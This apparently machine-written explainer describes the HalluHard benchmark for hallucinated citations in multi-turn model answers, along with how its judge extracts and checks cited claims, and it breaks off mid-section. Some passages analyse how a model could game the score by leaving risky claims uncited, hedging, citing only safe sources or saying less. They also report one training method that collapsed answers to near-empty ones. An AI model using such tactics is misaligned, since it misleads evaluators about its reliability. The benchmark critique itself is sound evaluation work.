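# How HalluHard checks multi-turn model answers for hallucinated claims

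## What HalluHard asks models to do

HalluHard tests how often language models make factual statements that no source supports. A language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to prompts; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model may cite a court case that never existed, or recommend a software package that nobody has written, in the same tone it uses for established facts. People call this hallucination. In everyday use, the word covers almost any confident falsehood from a chatbot, but HalluHard uses it only for factual statements without a supporting source.

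*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test in February 2026. Dongyang Fan, Sebastien Delsad and Nicolas Flammarion work at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. Their co-author Maksym Andriushchenko belongs to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the Tübingen AI Center, all in Germany. The Center for Digital Trust's catalogue entry, *HalluHard* (C4DT, 2026), places the project in EPFL's Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory, which Martin Jaggi heads. The code is public, so other groups can run the test on newer models.

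The February 2026 results cover 17 model configurations, each of which wrote three answers per conversation. That makes tens of thousands of long answers, too many for people to check against the literature by hand, so software grades them. Researchers often use one language model to grade another, which is known as "LLM-as-a-judge". *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper from the company Vectara, describes FaithJudge, which uses a pool of human-labelled hallucinations to grade how closely models stick to documents supplied to them. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents and the model answers from them.) HalluHard's judge has a harder task because it isn't given the documents. It combines calls to a language model with web search and document reading to find the evidence before it grades.

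Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because models already scored close to perfect on older tests, which made it hard to distinguish good models from one another. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions with one undisputed answer each. GPT-5-thinking with web search answered 95.1% of them correctly, and about 3% of the items are probably faulty, so there is almost no room for improvement. LongFact requires longer answers, but on topics that are thoroughly documented online, and the GPT-5 family hallucinated at a rate of only around 1% on it without browsing. Fan and colleagues therefore chose fields where mistakes do real harm and where much of the relevant detail rarely appears online. They also made each conversation three turns long, where a turn is one question and the model's answer.

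### The 950 seed questions

Each conversation opens with a seed question, which is the same for every model tested. HalluHard has 950 seed questions: 250 on legal cases, 250 on research papers, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on coding. Language models wrote many of them, and people who know the field reviewed those.

Most of the legal questions come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which used them to test commercial legal research tools. The same team explains in Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* that it wrote more than 200 open-ended queries by hand. Some are about doctrine or recent changes in the law, and others are built around a user's mistaken idea of what the law is. On these queries, Lexis+ AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated more than 34% of the time. Fan and colleagues kept four types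 of open-ended question from this collection: bar exam problems, changes in the law, Supreme Court cases (labelled SCALR) and the content of legal rules (labelled Rule QA).

To reach 250, they had a language model write 50 more questions in the style of past California bar exams, and a law student checked the results. The State Bar of California's *California Bar Examination Essay Questions and Selected Answers* (2024), for example, contains five essay questions from one sitting, each with two answers by applicants who passed. The State Bar warns that these are not model answers, so they would make a poor answer key, but HalluHard doesn't need one. In one of HalluHard's legal questions, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and the model must decide whether a witness's testimony is admissible. The witness would testify that, the night before the crime, the mechanic spoke of leaving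 to visit his mother in a city 1,000 miles away.

Fan and colleagues had the model GPT-5-mini write the research questions from the abstracts of papers on arXiv, an online repository of scientific articles. They used only papers published up to 2023. The earliest training cutoff they list for a tested model is May 2024, so the papers were old enough to have been in the training data of every model with a known cutoff. Half of the questions come from little-known papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. A typical question asks how survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes until an event such as death occurs, handles cases where the event has not happened by the end of the study.

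The medical questions were made in a similar way. Fan and colleagues downloaded guidelines, such as those from NICE, the British body that issues clinical guidance, converted them to text and selected those available before 2023. GPT-5-mini then wrote questions in the style of a written exam. One requires the model to discuss how protein kinase inhibitors work in cancer treatment, what they typically target and how this affects their clinical use.

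The sample questions on research and medicine do not name the paper or guideline they came from. The model has to choose what to cite, and the judge later checks the answer against those sources rather than the document behind the question. A question based on an obscure abstract can therefore get an answer that relies on a standard textbook, which affects how to interpret the split between little-known and famous papers.

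HalluHard builds its coding questions from a template, a method taken from *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), which studied how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. Such recommendations are a security risk because an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code. Each prompt joins an opening phrase, with a gap for the programming language, to a description of a task. *Importing Phantoms* used JavaScript, Python and Rust, while HalluHard uses Python, Scala, R and Elixir. Scala and Elixir have far fewer users than Python. One question reads: "Give examples of five Scala libraries which Implement a gossip protocol for cluster sync." (A gossip protocol keeps a group of machines up to date by having them pass updates to one another.) A model that can name only three such libraries may invent two more to reach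 five.

### One conversation, turn by turn

The target model, which is the model under test, first answers the seed question. A second language model, called the user model, then reads the conversation so far and writes a follow-up question in place of a human. The target model answers it, and the two models repeat this exchange once, for a total of three questions and three answers.

The project's website, *HalluHard*, illustrates this with a conversation about hallucination itself. It opens with the question of what people mean when they say that LLMs hallucinate. The target model explains that the term usually refers to confident statements without reliable evidence, and cites a 2023 paper. The user model then asks for a straightforward benchmark, or standard test. The target model recommends SimpleQA, cites the paper that introduced it, and says the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive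 knowledge". The user model finds that test rather simplistic and asks about open-ended answers instead. The target model then describes how LongFact breaks a long answer into small facts and checks each one.

The second answer contains a mistake that a reader can find only by opening the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists and the citation is correct, but SimpleQA was designed to have questions whose answers do not change over time, which is close to the opposite of what the target model wrote.

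The procedure also has a compact notation. Let qᵢ be the question at turn i, rᵢ the answer and Hᵢ the history of the conversation up to that point. The seed question q₁ leads to the answer r₁, and the two together form H₁. At each later turn:

- the user model writes qᵢ on the basis of Hᵢ₋₁;
- the target model writes rᵢ on the basis of Hᵢ₋₁ and qᵢ;
- the new pair joins the history, so that Hᵢ = Hᵢ₋₁ ∪ (qᵢ, rᵢ).

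The target model thus receives the entire conversation every time, including any errors in its own earlier answers. Fan and colleagues wanted to capture this because a model can build on a mistake from its first answer when it writes its third. On the research questions, they found that roughly 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers, depending on the model, appeared again later in the same conversation.

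For the legal questions, Fan and colleagues have the user model act as a legal assistant. It must write one question that a practitioner or student might naturally ask next. The question must be about particular precedents or principles, and it must not be generic or repetitive. The paper does not name the model that plays this role.

Every target model gets the same seed question, but the follow-up questions depend on the model's earlier answers. If one model gives a detailed answer full of case names and another gives a brief, cautious one, the user model has different material to work with, and the second and third questions may differ in difficulty. Comparisons between models are therefore best controlled at the first turn. A fixed script would remove this difference, but its follow-ups would often not fit what the target model had just written. Adapting the questions is defensible because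 real users also respond to the answer in front of them.

### Why every factual sentence needs a citation

Fan and colleagues append an instruction to every question, including the seed and both follow-ups, that the target model must support its factual claims with inline citations, which name the source at the point where the answer relies on it. In the version for legal questions, any sentence that relies on a legal authority or an outside factual source must end with its citation, and the model should cite cases and statutes precisely, down to the page or paragraph. Any source in a reference list at the end must also appear in the text.

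The citation requirement makes long, free-form answers checkable. A short question, such as the year of a treaty, needs only an answer key, but no key could list every good explanation of how survival analysis handles incomplete data. If a checker searched the whole web for evidence on a statement and found nothing, the statement might be false, or the evidence might be on page 40 of a document that the search engine didn't return. With a citation, the checker only has to determine whether the cited document exists and whether it contains what the answer attributes to it.

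Fan and colleagues write elsewhere in their paper that they require verbatim quotations from sources, but the legal instruction they print requires precise citations, not quotations. A checker could search the source for a quotation's exact words. Without one, it has to judge whether a paraphrase is faithful, and people can disagree about that.

The instruction to cite sources also makes the test harder than an ordinary chat. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine rarely demands a reference for each sentence. In HalluHard, a model without web search has to recall authors, titles, years and page numbers from its training, and it can get any of them wrong. The scores therefore measure how models perform when they must show their sources, which lawyers and researchers need more than casual users do.

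Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that has since been superseded, had the lowest average hallucination rate in the February 2026 results, at 30.2% with web search. Its rate without web search was 60.0%. Press coverage tended to treat these numbers as error rates. For example, The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that the model produced incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. That reading is too loose, because a statement can be true even if the source cited for it doesn't support it.

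The judge first extracts individual statements from the answers, each with its citation. It then searches the web for evidence and reads what it finds, including full papers where it can get them. For each statement, it decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether that source supports the statement. A statement that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked statements that fail. Code rarely comes with citations, so the judge checks each coding answer as a whole for packages and functions that do not exist.

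## What HalluHard counts as a hallucination

Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as an ungrounded statement, meaning one that neither the model's training knowledge nor the documents in its context support. Whether the statement is true doesn't matter, so a correct guess counts as a hallucination, while a false statement can be grounded if the model learned it from a mistaken textbook.

The two kinds of support are "in-parameter" and "in-context". In-parameter support is whatever the model retains from its training text, held in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In-context support comes from documents in the text the model receives when it answers, such as a file a user pastes in or a web page a search tool returns. In HalluHard, models with web search can draw on both, while the others have to rely almost entirely on their parameters.

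Either kind of support is enough. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give an example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization, where the supplied text is the only authority, might call this a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering might not. Under HalluHard's definition the reply is grounded, because the model's training knowledge supports it. Fan and colleagues avoid the context-only standard because they think it partly measures whether a model obeys an instruction to use only the given text.

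### What the definition leaves out

Fan and colleagues do not count three kinds of error as hallucinations. One is a retrieval error, where a search tool returns irrelevant documents. Another is a flaw in the training data, which may be out of date or skewed. The last is faulty reasoning, such as 1 + 1 = 3. They argue that these errors reflect different abilities and need separate tests.

The remedies differ too. In *HalluLens*, another hallucination benchmark, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can hallucinate less by declining to answer when it is uncertain, but this doesn't add to its knowledge. Giving the model relevant documents adds to what it knows.

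The exclusions are hard to enforce. Suppose a model cites a real court case, draws a wrong conclusion from it and presents that conclusion as the court's ruling. This is a reasoning error, but HalluHard's judge will flag it because the case does not support the statement. The judge has only the statement and the source, so it cannot determine why they disagree. Outdated information can pass, however. If a medical answer accurately reports a guideline that its publisher has since withdrawn, the source exists and supports the statement. An accurate summary of an irrelevant web page passes for the same reason.

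### Three other definitions

HalluHard's definition of hallucination is closest to that of HalluLens, and Fan and colleagues describe the two as aligned. HalluLens distinguishes "extrinsic" hallucinations, which are inconsistent with the training data, from "intrinsic" ones, which are inconsistent with the input. It separates both from factuality, which is correctness measured against an outside authority, so a false answer that matches the training data is a factual error and not a hallucination. HalluLens therefore classifies TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, as a test of factuality, because a model that repeats a misconception from its training data is consistent with that data.

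Bang and colleagues measure extrinsic hallucination using Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, because they assume most advanced models have trained on it. One of their tests has 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o declined to answer only about 4% of them, and 45% of the answers it did give were wrong or unverifiable. Llama-3.1-405B had a lower rate, 27%, but declined to answer more than half of the questions.

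Fan and colleagues object that a conflict with Wikipedia does not prove a conflict with the training data, because the model may have learned a fact from another source. This objection is strongest for long answers on specialized subjects and much weaker for questions on which sources rarely disagree, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951.

HalluWorld takes a different approach and tests for contradiction instead of missing support. It builds on the definition by Liu, Gangal and colleagues, which has three components:

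- a reference world, which is a specification of what is true for the task;
- a view function, which determines how much of that world the model can see;
- a conflict policy, which determines which source prevails when two disagree.

Together these assign each claim c, made in response to an input x, a truth value T(x, c) of true, false or unknown. An answer y contains a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y), the set of claims in y. A claim that nobody can evaluate is unknown and does not automatically count as a hallucination.

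*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses chess positions, small simulated grids of rooms and records of work on a Linux computer. If a model answers that White can capture Black's queen when a pawn blocks the way, a program can check the board and show that the claim is false, without needing a citation. HalluWorld also counts as hallucinations some mistakes that Fan and colleagues would probably attribute to reasoning. In the simulated rooms, GPT-5.5 was wrong on only 0.4% of questions about what it could observe directly, but on 25.3% of questions about cause and effect, such as what would happen after an action. This method needs a fully specified world, which nobody has for law or medicine.

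*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest of these definitions: "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content". Its categories include factual errors, outdated references, unfounded associations, invented sources and incomplete reasoning. In one example, a model recommends tetracycline to a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, although amoxicillin is the safe and effective treatment. HalluHard would flag that advice only if the model cited a source that did not support it.

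The broad definition suits a safety audit, because it makes no difference to a patient whether bad advice came from an old guideline, a reasoning error or an invented study. The narrow definition is more useful to a developer who wants to know what to fix. HalluHard uses the narrow one, so a hospital could not use its score to estimate how often a model gives dangerous advice.

### From the definition to citations

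The definition refers to a model's training data, which the judge never sees. Fan and colleagues get from the definition to something they can measure in four steps:

1. A statement is grounded if the model's training knowledge or its context supports it.
2. Outsiders cannot check the training data directly, so the model must cite a source for its factual statements.
3. If the judge can find the source and the source supports the statement, this is evidence that the model drew on that source, and the statement counts as grounded.
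4. If the judge cannot find the source, the statement counts as a hallucination.

A statement also counts as a hallucination if its source exists but does not fully support it.

The training data of some models is searchable. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for searching the data behind the OLMo models, all of which their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes. The tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and finds passages that match a model's answer word for word, in about four and a half seconds on average. It would not work on the models in HalluHard's February 2026 results, because none of them comes with its full training data. Even for OLMo, it would not settle whether a statement is grounded, because it misses paraphrases and its developers warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer or as evidence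 for it.

Even if a source supports a claim, the model may not have used that source to produce it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the statement. A model may answer from memory and then look for a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization.

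They tested this with Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from supplied documents. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents and asked the same questions again. When they added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document for it in 12% of the cases where the phrase reappeared in the answer. When they added it to a document that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, the figure was 57%. The higher figure is hard to interpret, because citing a relevant document that now contains the phrase could be reasonable.

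In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the internal workings of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran it on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones controlled the citation. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. They conclude that a model can produce a citation through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

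Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured this most directly in *Cited but Unused*. They changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the supplied passages and then repeated the question. If the model gave the false date, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original date, it had answered from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of those claims, about as often as they did for claims from the passages. The share of claims from memory depended on the size of the change, rising for one model from 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years to 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying the claims from memory.

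None of these experiments used a model from HalluHard's results, but together they make it unsafe to assume that a model drew on the document it cites. HalluHard doesn't need that assumption, because its definition accepts training knowledge as well as context. A statement that a model recalls from memory and then matches to a supporting page is still grounded, so the check mainly has to rule out guesses. A model without web search is unlikely to be guessing if it gives the right authors, title and year for an obscure paper and correctly reports a detail from it. A lucky guess is more plausible when the model makes a general statement and credits it to a famous textbook.

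The published prompt does not ask for verbatim quotations, which would have made the inference stronger. If a model without web access reproduces a distinctive sentence word for word, that sentence was almost certainly in its training data. A paraphrase is weaker evidence, because a model can often predict what a standard work contains from general knowledge of the subject.

There is a different problem with how HalluHard treats sources that the judge cannot find. Fan and colleagues call such a citation an "unambiguous" case of hallucination, but their own checks include a counterexample. The judge rejected a citation to *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a real appeals court decision from 2003, because its searches could not confirm the volume and page numbers. A human annotator confirmed them. Even when a citation is invented, the claim it supports may still be grounded. A model may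 have learned a legal rule correctly from many documents and then invented a case to go with it. A lawyer would want a warning about that answer, but the rule itself is grounded under the definition.

### Cases where the verdict and the definition differ

The table compares the definition, HalluHard's verdict and everyday usage in four cases. It applies to the legal, research and medical questions.

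| Statement | By the definition | HalluHard's verdict | In everyday usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, with a source that supports it | Grounded | Not flagged | Correct |
| True, with the wrong source | Grounded if training knowledge or context supports it | Flagged | Correct but badly sourced |
| False, but faithful to a mistaken source | Grounded | Not flagged | An error, and often called a hallucination |
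| False, with no citation | Hallucination, unless the model learned the falsehood in training | Not checked | Hallucination |

The SimpleQA example from HalluHard's website can illustrate all four. If a model correctly reports that SimpleQA's designers wanted answers that do not change over time, and cites the SimpleQA paper, the statement passes. If the model credits the same fact to the LongFact paper, which came out months before SimpleQA, the judge should flag the statement, even though the fact itself is true.

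Suppose a blog post wrongly describes SimpleQA as a test of current events. If a model repeats the mistake and cites the post, the statement passes because the post exists and supports it. If the model makes the same false statement without a citation, the statement does not affect the score, because the judge extracts and checks only statements that come with a source. Most people would consider that last case the clearest hallucination of the four.

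True statements that cite the wrong source raise the hallucination rate, while false statements that cite no source or accurately repeat a source's mistake lower it. The hallucination rate can therefore be higher or lower than the rate of false statements.

With web search, a model can also take a claim from one document and credit it to another, which Wallat and colleagues list among the ways a citation can be incorrect. Suppose a search returns two pages about a medicine, and the model takes the correct dose from one page but cites the other, which doesn't mention the dose. The statement is grounded under the definition because a document in the model's context supports it, but the judge flags it because the cited page doesn't support it.

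That verdict is defensible, since a reader who follows the citation will not find the dose either. But the model has miscited a real fact, which is a different fault from inventing one. On the research questions, Fan and colleagues found that 6.4% of claims by GPT-5.2-thinking with web search failed the check on whether the source exists, and 51.6% failed the check on whether it supports the claim. They do not report how many of the unsupported claims were supported by another page the model had retrieved.

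## Which statements in an answer get checked

For legal, research and medical answers, the judge first uses a language model called the extractor to list each source the answer cites and what the answer attributes to it. The judge checks nothing else in the answer, so the extractor's rules determine which errors can affect a model's score. Fan and colleagues publish the prompt they use for legal answers, and the prompts for research and medicine are similar.

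### What the extractor picks out

Each item on the list must have both a source and a statement that relies on it, so the extractor skips a court case that the answer only mentions, for example in a "see also" note or a bibliography.

Some answers list their citations at the end. The extractor accepts these only if they are clearly linked to a statement. The link is clear if a number in the text matches a numbered entry in the list, a short name such as "Brown" matches a full citation there, or the list is explicitly marked as support for the sentence before it. Otherwise, the extractor must leave the statement out, because its prompt does not allow guessing.

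Without the ban, the extractor could pair a statement with the wrong case, and the judge would find no support and flag the target model for the extractor's mistake. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, make the general point that inaccurate or incomplete claims compromise fact-checking. A drawback of the ban is that a model that ends its answer with an unnumbered reading list can avoid checks that a model with careful citations faces.

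HalluHard uses "atomic claim" in an unusual way, to mean an item with exactly one source. An older checker, FActScore, splits a text into facts that each contain a single piece of information, as described in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026). In HalluHard, a rule supported by three cases yields three items, while a sentence that credits one case with three findings can remain a single item.

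The question about the mechanic on trial for assault, whose witness would testify about his travel plans, can show how this works. Suppose a model answers:

> A statement about a person's plans is admissible to show that the person acted on them (*Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon*, 145 U.S. 285 (1892)). See also *Shepard v. United States*, 290 U.S. 96 (1933). This rule applies only in civil trials. I would need to check whether California has changed it.

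From these four sentences, the extractor should produce one item with four fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| `type` | case |
| `content` | The whole first sentence, copied word for word with its citation |
| `reference_name` | *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon*, 145 U.S. 285 (1892) |
| `holding_or_description` | A statement about a person's plans is admissible to show that the person acted on them |

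The type can also be a constitutional provision, a statute, an article or "other". The extractor skips *Shepard*, which is also a real case, because the answer attributes nothing to it. It also skips the last sentence because that sentence expresses uncertainty.

The third sentence is false, because courts also apply the *Hillmon* rule in criminal trials. A defence lawyer who believed it might not offer useful evidence. But HalluHard doesn't check the sentence, because it has no citation, so the answer can still get a perfect score.

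Fan and colleagues tested the extractor on ten answers to research questions. Two annotators independently listed the claims, and the researchers then reviewed the disagreements. The extractor found 128 claims. Both annotators had listed 120 of these, and one annotator alone had listed four more. Of the remaining four, three were valid claims both annotators had overlooked, and one was a mistake by the extractor. The extractor missed none of the claims the annotators found.

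This is good evidence that the extractor follows its rules, although ten answers are a small sample and none was legal or medical. The check also doesn't show whether the extractor would produce the same list twice. Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice with another tool, VeriScore, and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half. HalluHard's extractor may be more consistent, because a citation is easier to recognize than a checkable fact.

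### Five claims from each answer

The ten test answers contained about 13 claims each, and checking that many for every model would be expensive. Fan and colleagues therefore use only 100 of the 250 seed questions in each of the legal, research and medical domains, and check five randomly chosen claims per answer. With three answers per conversation, this gives at most 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 claims per model in each domain. If an answer has fewer than five claims, they check all of them.

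A second reason for the fixed sample is that a model can look more accurate by saying less. HalluHard argues that checking the same number of claims from every answer reduces this problem.

The usual remedy is to measure recall as well as precision. *Beyond Precision* (2026) defines factual precision as the extent to which evidence supports an answer's claims, and factual recall as the extent to which the answer covers the facts that matter for the question. Amatya and colleagues use a simple version. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then:

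- precision is P = S/T;
- recall is R = min(1, S/K), where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks;
- the combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R).

When K is 20, a short answer with three claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.15, which gives a combined score of 0.26. A long answer with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, which gives a combined score of 0.89.

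HalluHard's judge would check all three claims in the short answer and flag none, then check five from the long answer and flag one on average. The short answer still scores better, with an error rate of 0% compared with an expected 20% for the long one, because a random sample has the same expected share of errors as the full list. Sampling stops one very long answer from outweighing many shorter ones, which makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't replace a measure of recall.

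Amatya and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five methods intended to make models more factual. One method, FAITH, reduced the model's long answers to a sentence or even a word. Its biographies contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, down from 12.0 before the training. Precision still rose slightly, from 0.351 to 0.374, while recall fell from 0.472 to 0.019.

On another set of questions, FAITH often gave answers with no claims. Its precision was 0.101 when these answers were scored as zero and 0.781 when the researchers left them out. HalluHard in effect leaves them out, because an answer without claims adds nothing to the count.

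A model can also raise its score by making safe claims. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect precision score. To prevent this, *Core* counts only claims that are informative and unique. HalluHard's legal prompt has no such filter, so a model could cite famous cases for their well-known rulings, leave its doubtful statements uncited, and score better than a model that cited everything.

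The February 2026 results show no clear sign that models benefited from saying less. Fan and colleagues tested two of the models on the legal questions at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Claims (maximum 1,500) | Different sources cited | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 1,267 | 647 | 46.4% |
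| GPT-5.2 | Low | 1,449 | 798 | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 1,472 | 882 | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 1,477 | 920 | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 1,184 | 734 | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 1,389 | 895 | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 1,454 | 1,073 | 44.8% |

GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was highest when it made the fewest claims and lowest when it made the most. Claude Opus 4.5 made 270 more claims at high effort than at low effort, but its rate hardly changed. This comparison can't isolate the effect of length because more reasoning may also make each claim more accurate. Fan and colleagues suggest that longer, more detailed answers create more opportunities to hallucinate, which fits the rise in GPT-5.2's rate from low to medium effort but not the drop at high effort.

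The number of claims also varied more than the design implies. Claude Opus 4.5 at low effort fell 316 claims short of the maximum, so at least 64 of its 300 answers contained fewer than five claims. Those answers may have been brief, cautious or badly cited, but the totals don't show which.

### Statements without a citation

The citation instruction should keep uncited statements rare, but a model that ignores it loses nothing.

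Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give some idea in *ReportBench* of what a checker misses when it skips uncited statements. They had AI systems write surveys of academic literature, then checked cited and uncited statements separately. Two Gemini models with web access each judged every uncited statement three times, and the majority verdict was used. Depending on the system, 82% to 99% of the uncited statements were correct, while 31% to 79% of the cited statements matched their sources.

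These figures suggest that most of the statements HalluHard's extractor skips may well be true. They don't show that models are more careful when they leave out a citation, because it is easier for a statement to be true than to match one particular source. Although most of its uncited statements were true, Gemini Deep Research still made roughly four false ones per report, out of about 50.

A stricter method counts a missing citation as an error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures citation recall, using software to decide first whether a sentence needs a citation and then whether the sources given support it. Doubtful statements can't escape this check by being left uncited, but true statements also fail if they need a citation and have none.

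Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in reports by AI-Q, Nvidia's research system, and found that the component that assembles the final text introduced 84.7% of them. About 31% of that component's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. If HalluHard counted both kinds of error, its score might largely reflect how well models cite.

*CompareDR* (2026) avoids the problem by giving each claim two verdicts. The first is whether the original citation supports the claim, with a separate label for claims that have no citation. The second is whether any of the available evidence supports the claim. The judge may not use extra evidence to make up for a bad citation. In the *Hillmon* example, the false sentence about civil trials would be labeled uncited in the first verdict and, if the judge had the right evidence, contradicted in the second.

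HalluHard could report a second verdict like this without changing its definition of hallucination, but the judge would then have to search the whole web for evidence on uncited statements. The citation requirement was meant to remove that difficulty.

### When a model says it does not know

The extractor skips statements that express the model's own uncertainty, lack of access to a source or need to check one. If the extractor lets one through, the judge's prompt requires a check for abstentions before anything else, and an abstention never counts as a hallucination.

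A sentence that combines a claim with a hedge, such as "I believe *Shepard* narrowed this rule, but please verify," is harder to handle. The extractor's prompt includes an instruction to skip hedging entirely, but none for the claim attached to it. If the extractor drops the whole sentence, a model can keep any risky citation from being checked by adding "I believe". If it keeps the claim and removes the hedge, the judge grades a cautious statement as if it were a certain one.

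Most benchmarks discourage abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that they typically award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 10% chance of being right should guess. Under HalluHard's rules, a wrong guess can count against the model, but abstaining does not.

A model can lower its expected hallucination rate by including a claim it is unsure of, as long as that claim is less likely to fail than the model's average claim. Claude Opus 4.5 without web search had a rate of 84.0% on the research questions, so even a citation with a one-in-four chance of passing would have lowered its expected rate. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues note, and would give HalluHard no claims to grade.

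Fan and colleagues studied abstention in a separate experiment with 350 short questions on art, geography, history, research and science. For art and research, they compared invented items with real but obscure ones, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question is about the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real artwork by Abir Karmakar, and another is about which gallery represents the invented *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*.

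Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues think this is because an invented title doesn't appear in the training data, while an obscure real one may appear just enough to prompt a guess. GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning switched on, especially on obscure items, but the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

Models also abstained much more often on these short questions than in HalluHard's long answers. Abstention therefore probably affected the main scores less than it would have in a test with short questions.

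## How the judge finds and reads the evidence

For each claim the extractor lists, HalluHard's judge has to find the cited source and read enough of it to decide whether the source supports the claim. Fan and colleagues compared their judge with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), an automatic checker that Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. SAFE also searches the web, but it doesn't open the pages it finds.

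### How SAFE checks a fact

SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into individual facts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe what happens to each fact next:

1. SAFE rewrites the fact so that it makes sense alone. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" needs the film's name, for example.
2. It drops the fact if it seems irrelevant to the question.
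3. It writes a search query, sends it to Google and keeps the snippets from the top three results. It does this five times for every fact.
4. It decides from the snippets whether the evidence supports the fact.

Amatya and colleagues cite VeriScore, which argues that the relevance check in step 2 removes many claims that a checker could have verified. HalluHard has no relevance check, because its extractor keeps any claim with a citation.

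The snippets are a bigger problem. A snippet is the line or two that a search engine shows under each result to help people choose which page to open. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, SAFE had to check the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia article has several paragraphs about his stage work, but the snippets contained little more than his date of birth, his profession and some film titles, so SAFE marked the claim as unsupported.

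More searches don't necessarily help. When SAFE checked whether the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, it kept getting the same snippet, in which "Academy Awards, USA" directly follows "75 wins & 50 nominations". Those totals cover every award the film was up for, but SAFE read them as 50 Academy Award nominations and rejected a true claim. Another checker found a Wikipedia snippet with the right number in a single search, so in this case the repeated results contributed as much to the error as the short text did.

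That other checker was BAFE, which Zhao and colleagues built themselves. It first compares each fact with a Wikipedia page, and runs one Google search only if the page doesn't support the fact. On 786 facts from biographies, BAFE agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for SAFE. This suggests that checking one full page can help more than running several extra searches, although BAFE also differs from SAFE in other ways, such as reading the titles of search results.

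In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) found a similar weakness in models that answer questions with web search. They asked about facts that had changed after the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. Answers based on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Models may open pages more often for some questions than for others, so this gap doesn't prove that reading the page made the answers more accurate.

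A second experiment is more convincing. Walters and colleagues asked the model gemma-4-31b to check 50 outdated claims about sport. When it had to find the right page in a list of search results, it accepted 14 of the claims, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the same page into its prompt, it accepted none.

Snippets are even less suitable for HalluHard than for SAFE. SAFE can use a snippet from any reliable page, but HalluHard needs the cited paper or ruling, and the relevant sentence may be deep inside it. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes another checker, FaStFact, that also reads beyond snippets, collecting text from whole documents for the same reason.

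### HalluHard's search, step by step

HalluHard's judge handles each legal, research or medical claim as follows:

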